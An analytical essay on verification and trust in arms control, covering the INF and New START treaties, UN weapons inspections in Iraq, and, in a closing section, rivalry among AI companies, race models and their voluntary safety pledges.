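According to Kydd's theory of reassurance, the Americans came to trust Gorbachev because he took steps that a hostile Soviet leader would have refused. He accepted the larger share of the INF cuts, withdrew from Afghanistan, reduced Soviet forces in Europe, and in 1989 let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. The stakes of these steps rose over time, much as they do in Kydd's model.

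The INF Treaty is a weak example on its own, because the Soviet Union kept thousands of long-range warheads that could hit the same European cities. Even a hostile government could have signed it without much risk. Wheeler and colleagues reply that nobody can measure vulnerability from outside, and that many Soviet officers sincerely thought the concessions dangerous. Akhromeyev's anger also supports Kydd's argument, because it shows that the most suspicious Soviet leaders did want to reject inspections. But the Americans could not hear the Politburo's debates, so they had to judge for themselves how much the Soviet Union was risking.

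A rival explanation is that the Soviet economy was in such trouble that any leader would have had to make concessions, so Gorbachev's concessions revealed weakness rather than good intentions. Wheeler and his co-authors accept that he could hardly have won domestic support for his policies without the economic decline, but they argue that his main rivals for the leadership in 1985, Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, would probably have continued the confrontation.

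Guesses about what two men would have done if they had led the Soviet Union are not strong evidence. The timing is more persuasive, because the economy was already doing badly in 1983, when the Soviet Union walked out of the talks in response to new American missiles in Europe. Poverty also explains some concessions better than others. A government short of money has an obvious reason to bring its soldiers home, but it saves little by destroying missiles it has already paid for or by letting American inspectors live outside its missile factory.

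Another explanation is that reform inside the Soviet Union did the most to change American leaders' minds, by showing them that Gorbachev held liberal beliefs and that new institutions might protect those beliefs. This is compatible with Kydd's theory, since a hostile dictator would also avoid contested elections, but it gives arms control a smaller role. The most reasonable reading is that the INF Treaty opened the way, but that American leaders were persuaded mostly by the steps of 1988 and 1989, which a hostile state would have been far less willing to take.

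### When one side suspects a violation

The Americans negotiated the INF Treaty when they already had good evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking an earlier one, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space.

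In October 1989, Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the legislature that the Krasnoyarsk radar openly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the government later dismantled it. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) use the case to argue against the common view that a state must answer for past cheating before others sign a new agreement with it. The superpowers had signed the INF Treaty two years before the admission and were already well into talks on the next treaty, START I.

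The admission was some evidence of good faith, since it conceded that Reagan's hard-liners had been right. But the Soviet government conceded less than it might appear, because satellites had already photographed the radar and American visitors had walked around it in 1987. Admitting a violation that everyone knows about is little evidence of whether a government is hiding others. The Soviet government was still hiding its biological weapons programme, which satellites could not detect.

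Most suspicions never become public accusations. From the ABM Treaty onwards, American agreements with Moscow set up joint commissions where officials from both sides could raise suspicions privately. In 1973, for example, the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was digging missile silos of an unfamiliar design. If they were for extra missiles, they broke the limits agreed the year before. The Americans asked about them in the commission, and the Soviet side said they were underground control posts. As more intelligence came in, the Americans concluded that this was true. The Soviet Union also complained that shelters the United States had put over some of its own silos during building work blocked the view from space. The Americans eventually made the shelters smaller.

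A commission lets the side whose act was misread see what the other side saw. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, well-meaning parties need this information to recover. Through the commission, Soviet officials learned which silos had alarmed the Americans and could explain them or offer more evidence. Otherwise, they would have seen only that the Americans were becoming more hostile, and would have had to guess why. Privacy also helps, because neither government has to back down in front of its own public. But a commission cannot rule on who is right, and it works badly when the accuser is afraid to reveal how it got its information.

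### How New START verification worked

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, came into force in February 2011. It capped each side's long-range nuclear forces at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) mostly covers what happened after Russia stopped cooperating, but it also gives a good description of how the treaty worked as it explains what the United States lost.

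Verification started with a database in which each side declared, twice a year, how many warheads it had deployed on its land-based missiles, on its submarines and at each base. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. Between declarations, each side had to notify the other whenever an item changed status or location, for instance when a missile went into storage or a bomber left the country for more than 24 hours. Each government therefore always had an up-to-date list of what the other claimed to have and where.

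To check the list, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). When inspectors arrived at a missile base, their hosts had to declare the number of warheads on every deployed missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover each warhead, so that the inspectors saw how many there were but not what they looked like.

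Counting the warheads on one missile was a useful check because the hosts had to commit to their declared counts before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose. If one missile in five carried more warheads than declared, spread evenly over the bases, a single random pick would find a violation with a probability of 20%, and ten picks in a year would find at least one with a probability of 89%. If only one missile in fifty did, ten picks would find a violation just 18% of the time. The inspections were therefore good at deterring large-scale cheating but poor at finding a handful of extra warheads, which would hardly have mattered militarily.

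Satellites provided much of the remaining information, and the treaty banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites. The two countries could also exchange flight-test data on up to five missile launches a year. They took questions to a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in the treaty's first year each side used all 18 of its inspections and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications. The Americans also showed the Russians a B-2 stealth bomber and demonstrated that the B-1B could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Over the treaty's life, the two sides made 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

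### How the agreements broke down

The INF Treaty failed first. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. For more than three years it did not say publicly which missile it meant, apparently to protect its intelligence sources, and Russia complained that it could not answer such a vague charge. At the end of 2017 American officials identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could fly only 480 kilometres, which was within the treaty's limit. It also claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

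The treaty's joint commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling anything. In January 2019 Russian officers showed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officials and journalists. The Americans stayed away, saying that looking at a missile's canister cannot establish its range. The United States announced its withdrawal the next month and left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, more than a decade before the dispute, so both sides had to argue from national intelligence that they would not fully share, about a property much harder to see than a radar in Siberia. Even so, better checks might not have saved the treaty, because inspectors can expose cheating but can't make a treaty attractive again to a party it no longer suits. In *No Losers*, Perkovich accepts that Russia cheated, but suggests that a party will be tempted to cheat or leave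 if the military balance has shifted against it since the signing, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way.

An agreement can also fail when nobody is cheating. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The American secretary of state, John Kerry, told a sceptical public that not one sentence of the deal depended on trust. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump still withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits.

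Kerry was right about only one side of the deal. The other parties could reimpose sanctions if Iran cheated, but Iran had no comparable protection if a new American president left the deal. Wheeler and his colleagues distinguish between trusting someone's intentions and trusting their ability to keep a promise. The inspections did not cover whether Washington could keep its promises. Perkovich reports that many countries now doubt whether the United States is a trustworthy negotiating partner, since it had also left the ABM Treaty in 2002 while Russia was complying.

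The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. By the time the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine. Russia refused visits in August, saying that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from making visits, and in November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia would return only if Britain and France joined future arms talks and the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

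Putin also complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. His complaint was self-serving, since Russia had started the war, but it describes a real problem. Egel and Vaynman note that an inspection meant to confirm compliance can also make a base easier to attack, and this risk is harder to overlook when the base is under attack.

The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications, so each government lost information about the other's forces. Russia promised to stay within the limits. In its last declaration, in September 2022, it had reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the cap. The U.S. State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead cap by a small number for part of the year. The department called this a serious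 compliance concern but did not think Russia's behaviour threatened American security.

While New START was working, the two sides would have handled the same suspicion routinely. Russia would have reported a figure in its next data update, American inspectors would have checked it in a few inspections, and the commission would have discussed anything that still looked odd. Instead, in December 2024 Russia repeated its promise and declined to discuss the American concerns. The State Department admitted that inspections would not have removed all doubt. Without them, a possible discrepancy of perhaps a few warheads became an official reason to distrust Russia.

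### After New START

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to New START's main limits for another year. The offer did not include verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. Just before the treaty expired, negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump then announced that he wanted a new, better treaty instead. His officials want it to cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join because its arsenal is still much smaller than Russia's or America's.

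Six days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. Each side now has to guess whether the other is keeping to them. Both have spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two deployed arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded everything, though it considers that very unlikely. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers but not the warheads inside a missile, so each government has to plan for the unlikely case too.

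The leaders of the United States, Russia and China held their first three-way meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They reaffirmed Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and did not mention treaty negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

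This reveals very little about a government's intentions, since one with hostile plans could have signed it just as easily. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests modest ways to give it substance. The United States, Russia and China could warn each other before missile launches, which Russia already does with each of the other two. China could set up a round-the-clock centre for urgent messages, as the United States and Russia did long ago. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used theirs to assure Moscow that their forces were not going on alert against Russia. Confidence-building measures like these need less trust than a treaty does.

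A more ambitious idea is for the United States, Russia and China to promise informally to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers each, the New START limit. China is unlikely to reach that number even if it fills every launcher it has, so the promise would barely restrict it now. The European Council on Foreign Relations warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification.

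### Whether arms control needs good relations

*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) builds on the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States could easily sign a treaty with Britain or France but doesn't need one. It does need limits on Russia and China, but those governments want to overturn the international order that Washington wants to preserve. On this view, weapons are a symptom of that conflict, and trying to limit them is useless or worse. Trachtenberg adds that the Soviet Union built up its offensive missiles after signing the ABM Treaty and cheated on many of the agreements it signed.

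Egel and Vaynman reply that rivals have signed treaties both when relations were good and when they were bad, and that the INF talks took place amid considerable tension. They argue that states don't need to trust each other to negotiate, as long as each sees something to gain. Perkovich thinks that better relations make treaties possible and that treaties then improve relations further.

The sceptics are right that a treaty needs a political opening. In 1985 the Soviet Union changed its leader, with no change in inspection technology. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten the superpowers into serious talks, and that today's leaders have had no comparable scare. Each also hopes to trade its cooperation on weapons for concessions elsewhere, as Russia did in 2023 when it made inspections conditional on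 American policy in Ukraine.

But Trachtenberg concludes too quickly from Soviet cheating that Moscow never had any interest in restraint. A state may cheat out of fear as well as aggression, and Gorbachev's government corrected the Krasnoyarsk violation when it could have kept denying it. Gray's line also fits the last years of New START badly. Relations between Washington and Moscow were about as bad as at any time since the early 1980s and inspections had stopped, but American intelligence found no large Russian build-up. Russia may not have wanted more warheads. The Federation of American Scientists offers another explanation, that both countries had planned their new weapons over many years on the assumption that the limits would hold. If so, the treaty kept restraining them for some time after they had stopped trusting each other.

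## Weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991–2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council sent in inspectors with much wider powers than the superpowers had accepted in the INF Treaty. Sanctions and inspections led Iraq to destroy its chemical and biological weapons and give up its nuclear programme by 1996. But after twelve years of these measures, the American government was still not persuaded that Iraq had disarmed. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, chiefly on the grounds that Iraq still had banned weapons or was trying to make them.

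### How much a state can afford to show

Arms races waste both sides' money, yet treaties to prevent them are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a transparency-security trade-off. A state can show that it is complying by letting the other side inspect it, but the other side may also learn enough to threaten its security. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because inspections could address that fear.

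The model has two states, a suspect that might arm and an inspecting state. In each round, the inspecting state either attacks or proposes a way to divide what they are disputing. The suspect chooses whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer, then secretly decides whether to invest in arms. Arming may take several rounds to succeed, and the inspecting state may detect the effort before then. Openness to monitoring makes detection more likely, but it also makes an attack more rewarding for the inspecting state. An "attack" here can be an invasion, support for a coup, sanctions or a matching arms build-up.

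A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose the two states have 100 units to divide. If the inspecting state attacks now, it gets 60, the suspect gets 10, and the war destroys the other 30. If the suspect manages to arm in secret, it can get 70. The inspecting state won't settle for less than the 60 it could win by force, so a deal can give the suspect at most 40. Let d be the probability that the inspecting state catches a cheat in time and attacks. The suspect will keep the deal if

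40 ≥ 70(1 − d) + 10d,

which means that d must be at least 50%. If spies and satellites are already that good, the deal needs no inspectors. If they aren't, inspectors have to make up the difference.

Coe and Vaynman prove that when inspections reveal only whether a state is secretly arming, and give away no military advantage, imperfect monitoring can always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. For example, even if secret arms were worth 90 to the suspect instead of 70, a 62.5% chance of detecting them would be enough.

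Suppose the inspectors also find out where the suspect's leader sleeps, which raises the value of an attack from 60 to 70. The suspect's share drops to 30, so d has to rise to two thirds. That takes more inspections, which reveal still more. The suspect can also throw the inspectors out and race to arm. If it has a one-in-six chance of finishing before the attack comes, the race is worth 20. Once inspections raise the value of an attack above 80, no division of the 100 units will satisfy both sides.

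Coe and Vaynman look for this pattern in three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the yard. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspectors. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how depleted its military stocks were, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

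Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when checking a freeze would have required inspectors. The SALT I agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had become able to count missile launchers. It limited silos and submarines, which satellites could see, instead of missiles. This fits the theory well, although Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union had another reason to dislike the freeze, which would have left it with fewer missiles than the United States.

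Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's third case. The arms races in the three periods they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which they take as a sign that the trade-off explains a substantial part of all failures to control arms. It may, but the 40% measures the size of these arms races, and the trade-off was only one of the reasons they continued.

### What the inspectors found

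Resolution 687, which the Security Council passed in April 1991, required Iraq to give up all nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq, as the Arms Control Association points out. Severe economic sanctions, in place since Iraq invaded Kuwait, would remain until the Security Council was satisfied, and the United States and Britain could each veto lifting them.

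Braut-Hegghammer (2023), a political scientist who has collected the private papers of Iraqi officials and scientists, describes how Iraq decided what to declare. The senior weapons scientists advised disclosing everything at once, because nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the man in charge, decided to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. Staff were still taking documents out through the back door when inspectors arrived at the front. Within weeks, the inspectors had photographed a convoy of trucks removing equipment for making a nuclear weapon. Iraq denied for several days that it had a nuclear programme, then admitted it.

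By that October the CIA had concluded that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its options open, and much less because it feared revealing past misdeeds. This was a sensible reading of that summer's events, but according to Braut-Hegghammer, neither the CIA nor the main governments on the Security Council seriously reconsidered it over the next twelve years.

Iraq still had large stocks that the inspectors knew nothing about, and these were now a problem for it. It destroyed them secretly in the summer of 1991 and did not admit this until the following March. According to a briefing by UNSCOM (1998), Iraq had declared 48 working missiles and kept back 85, along with more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological ones.

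According to UNSCOM, inspectors still destroyed 38,537 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and the whole of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant. The nuclear inspectors dismantled a programme that might have produced a bomb within a few years. Their agency had missed the programme before the war, even though it was inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear sites. The embarrassment led to new rules that give its inspectors wider access in many countries.

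### Why Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed

Iraq had burned, blown up or buried the undeclared weapons without witnesses. The inspectors had to confirm that weapons they had never seen no longer existed, which required knowing how many there had been. Iraq said it had 127,941 chemical munitions in January 1991, according to UNSCOM figures published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Even records that were 99% accurate would have left nearly 1,300 munitions in doubt. Iraq's records were far less accurate, especially for the weapons it had used up in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Between 2004 and 2011 American forces found almost 5,000 old chemical munitions, which suggests that Iraq itself had lost track of some.

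Much of the evidence that could have closed these gaps was also incriminating. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that both continued denial and each new admission made sanctions less likely to end. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based largely on captured Iraqi records, gives an example. Iraq had papers that would have helped show what became of its missile propellant, but it hid them because they also showed that it had made one of the ingredients itself, which the inspectors did not know.

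The biological programme was even more dangerous to admit, because Iraq had tested the weapons on political prisoners. Senior officials privately talked about the Nuremberg trials. When UNSCOM produced strong evidence of the programme in 1995, they settled on a compromise that satisfied nobody, admitting that Iraq had made large quantities of biological agents but claiming that it had never put them into weapons.

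In August 1995, Hussein Kamil quarrelled with Saddam's family and fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government did not know what he would reveal, so it moved boxes of hidden documents to a chicken farm he owned and tipped off the inspectors. The documents described weapons that the inspectors had not suspected after four years of looking, and the episode convinced American officials that Iraq was excellent at deception. The CIA later judged that the government had made a genuine attempt to come clean while blaming Kamil.

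How much a fruitless search reassures officials depends on how likely they think inspectors were to find any hidden weapons. Suppose officials are 90% sure that a country has such weapons. If they think inspectors had a 90% chance of finding them, a fruitless search reduces their certainty to 47%. If they think the chance was only 10%, they will still be 89% sure. After 1995 many American officials had reason to think the chance was low. Coe and Vaynman report that the intelligence agencies' 2002 conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. The analysts did not expect to see direct evidence because Iraq was so good at hiding things.

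Coe and Vaynman think that inspectors could have established whether Iraq still had banned weapons programs if Iraq had let them watch every possible site all the time. They point out that an American-led team, the Iraq Survey Group, did establish this at modest cost after the invasion. But that team worked in an occupied country, with the former leaders in prison and access to their archives. Inspectors won't have these advantages when the government they are inspecting is still in power. Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that monitoring may miss a violation but never reports one that didn't happen, whereas Iraq appeared to be in violation for about seven years after it had stopped.

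### How spying damaged the inspections

After Kamil's defection, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq had concealed so much. The investigation led inspectors to Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons laboratory, and to the Special Security Organization, which had managed the concealment and also protected Saddam's life.

The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA placed its people on inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with Iraqis who were planning a coup. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN mission to plant listening devices. Iraqi intelligence had been tapping the inspectors' phones and faxes, so the government probably knew much of this already. In recorded meetings Saddam and his advisers discussed whether agreeing to particular inspections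 would endanger the regime, and almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with his security. A few American analysts noticed this, but their superiors generally took the obstruction as proof that the palaces contained weapons.

On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. It agreed to resume in November after the United States and Britain threatened to bomb, but UNSCOM soon reported that Iraq was obstructing its work again. The inspectors left on 16 December, and four days of air strikes followed. Iraq then declared that UNSCOM would never return. In March 1999 a UN panel made the case for a less intrusive system, according to IPS's *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work* (1999). For almost four years there were no UN disarmament inspectors in Iraq, and foreign governments grew more suspicious because they could no longer see what was happening there. In fact,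 when Iraqi scientists proposed new weapons projects, their superiors told them not to proceed because the projects would violate UN resolutions.

If an inspector spies for one side, the other has both a legitimate reason and a pretext for keeping inspectors out. It's hard to tell how much of Iraq's obstruction each explains. The obstruction was worst in 1991, when Iraq was hiding weapons and inspections had barely begun. In early 2002, Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American and British accusations. Braut-Hegghammer, who has read their reasons for deciding against it, reports that they worried about exposing former suppliers and breaking treaties against spreading weapons designs. They raised military secrecy only in connection with missiles.

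UNSCOM could not simply have avoided intelligence agencies, because it relied on governments for information about Iraq's foreign purchases. The Washington Institute reports that governments became more willing to share this information once UNSCOM had shown that it could keep secrets. The damage came from letting information flow back to governments for a purpose unrelated to disarmament. This probably did not cause Iraq's resistance, but it made the resistance of 1996–98 harder to overcome and helped to end UNSCOM.

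### The inspectors return

In November 2002, with American forces gathering nearby, the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, and Iraq let inspectors back in. They came from the nuclear agency and from UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. Iraqi officials had orders to let them in everywhere, even without an escort.

Iraq also had to prove in a few weeks that it had not restarted any weapons programs since 1998. Its officials compiled thousands of pages, but they were so afraid of giving the United States a pretext that they removed some historical details Iraq had declared years before. Iraq had no nerve gas, and to avoid a misunderstanding, officials also ordered staff never to mention it in communications. American and British officials saw the missing pages and careful language and concluded that Iraq was getting rid of evidence.

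In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had "on the whole cooperated rather well", in a briefing quoted in MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003). During their stay, his inspectors found no banned weapons except for some missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometres and a small number of empty chemical munitions. An UNMOVIC paper sorted about 100 old issues that were still unresolved into 29 groups. Iraqi scientists suggested ways to resolve many of them. Blix thought this would take months, or perhaps only weeks, but the invasion began on 20 March.

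Answers may not have made any difference. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides historians into two camps. One holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraqi weapons and their possible links to terrorists, and the other that it wanted to preserve American dominance and spread liberal government. Coe and Vaynman's view that full transparency would have prevented the war depends on the first camp being at least mostly right. Some evidence counts against their view. In March 2002, eight months before the inspectors returned, President George W. Bush reportedly told a group of senators that "we're taking him out". In March 2003 he said privately that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country.

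### Why Saddam did not do more

Saddam may have been glad that Iran, his old enemy, was unsure whether he still had chemical weapons, but that seems to have been a side effect rather than his aim. Many American investigators concluded after the war that he had been bluffing to create this doubt. UN inspectors had suggested the same thing as early as 1992, and *Beware of Dog*, an essay that draws on the FBI's interviews with Saddam in captivity, finds it plausible. A bluff would explain why he acted as if he were hiding weapons he didn't have. But *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support for this explanation in the captured records, and Coe and Vaynman regard the evidence as strongly against it. In 1998 Saddam assured his own colleagues, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Iraq also kept telling the world that it had no such weapons and handed over boxes of documents to prove it,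 which would be odd if it wanted Iran to believe otherwise.

Fear of a coup better explains the disputes over inspectors' access to palaces. It cannot explain Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991, which did nothing to protect Saddam's bodyguards and gave the inspectors a reason to stay for years. Saddam later told his American interrogators that destroying the weapons without UN supervision had been a mistake.

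Bad records and bad management explain much of the rest. When Saddam finally ordered full cooperation, many of his subordinates did not believe him, and ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to obey. Some scientists buried centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Foreign governments assumed that a dictator as feared as Saddam controlled his officials, so whenever a document was hidden, they took hiding it to be his policy.

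Saddam also increasingly believed that nothing he did would end sanctions. In August 1991 he was already complaining that he had given up his weapons and got nothing in exchange, "not even a piece of bread". He still tried for several years to get sanctions lifted. In November 1993 Iraq accepted permanent monitoring, which it had resisted for two years because, according to the Iraq Survey Group, it associated inspectors with continued sanctions. The CIA later thought that Iraq had expected this concession to get sanctions lifted at once. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. The following year Congress made Saddam's removal official policy. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with or without inspectors, and he chose sanctions without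 inspectors.

The central claim of *Sanctions with Inspectors* is that threats work only if the target believes that giving in will stop the punishment. This explains the events of 1998 very well. It explains 1991 less well, because Iraq hid the most when the promise to lift sanctions was most believable. As the chapter acknowledges, it also fails to explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, when it had less reason than ever to expect a reward. Apparently, a large enough threat can get inspectors admitted without any promise of relief. But by then the Iraqis dealing with the inspectors had lost hope, and in February 2003 one of them told Blix that the war would happen whatever Iraq or the UN did.

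American reluctance to reward Saddam had some justification. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he meant to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions were gone, so lifting them for good would have removed one of the main restraints on him. France and Russia wanted to ease the sanctions gradually in return for partial compliance. That would have given Iraq a reason to keep the monitors, and the Security Council could have stopped easing sanctions whenever the monitors found a violation. The United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first, which Iraq had already made impossible to prove.

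## AI companies and their safety pledges

The frontier AI companies have mostly written their own safety rules and chosen who may check them. Nobody has forced inspectors on them, as the Security Council did with Iraq. The companies also distrust one another. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading developers, exist because their founders did not want an existing developer to be the one to build advanced AI.

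### Companies founded on distrust

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to propose a new AI laboratory. Altman thought that humanity would almost certainly develop advanced AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before, and Musk was afraid of what would happen if DeepMind was first. The two men and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Their emails became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

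OpenAI's founders distrusted each other within two years of starting it. In September 2017, while they were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. Musk feared that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could use AI to become a dictator. Sutskever and Brockman said they shared this fear, and so would not accept a structure that let Musk become one. Musk left the board a few months later.

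Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said they left because OpenAI's leadership was not taking the risks seriously. Founders of a rival company have a commercial reason to call their old employer careless, so his account warrants some caution. The emails are better evidence because nobody wrote them for the public, though the parties to a lawsuit had an interest in which ones were released.

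Some people who distrusted the existing AI developers responded by founding new ones. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

### Why knowing a rival's strength can add to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models what happens when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its skill minus s. The fastest team builds the AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

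Imagine two such hostile teams whose skill levels are drawn at random from between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both take full precautions. A team that cut its precautions from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but its AI would then have a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Its chance of winning safely would therefore fall slightly, from 50% to 49%.

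Suppose both skill levels are public and one team leads by 0.3. The weaker team knows it will lose if it is careful, so it has no reason to take any precautions. The leader expects this and can take only 0.3 of precaution if it wants to stay ahead. The chance of disaster is then 70%. Averaged over all possible skill levels, it is about 42%, compared with zero when the teams knew nothing.

In general, when skill levels are public, a team with a lead of Δ takes precautions of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity. If enmity in the example were 0.5 instead of 1, the leader would take precautions of 0.6, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%. The weaker team would rather see its rival win carefully than win recklessly itself. More competitors increase the risk. In the first example, where nobody knows anyone's skill, adding a third team would raise the chance of disaster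 from zero to one third.

The model leaves out a good deal, including that real companies disagree about how likely a disaster is and that some precautions help them sell products. It also deals with knowledge of companies' skill at building AI, and does not show that knowing more about a rival's precautions is dangerous. An inspector could avoid the problem by reporting that a company keeps its safety rules without revealing how good its next AI system is. This is hard to arrange because the tests that show whether a system is dangerous also show what it can do.

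The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* summarises a newer two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The model has four outcomes: both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear being exploited, or the leader pauses while the other races to catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the others do. If that is right, the companies need penalties as well as reassurance. If they would hold back as long as their rivals did, they are in a security dilemma, and good verification might be enough.

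### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks and to protect their models from theft. Eight more companies joined that September. The commitments included no level of danger at which a company would have to stop, and no penalty for breaking them.

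At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each committed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which tests and safeguards must be in place before a company trains or releases more capable models. Each framework would also define the level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

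Companies could break even this promise with few consequences. The French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, both signed in Seoul. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged both to publish a full framework.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defines AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to define the fourth level before its models reached the third, so that it would not have to write the next set of rules under pressure.

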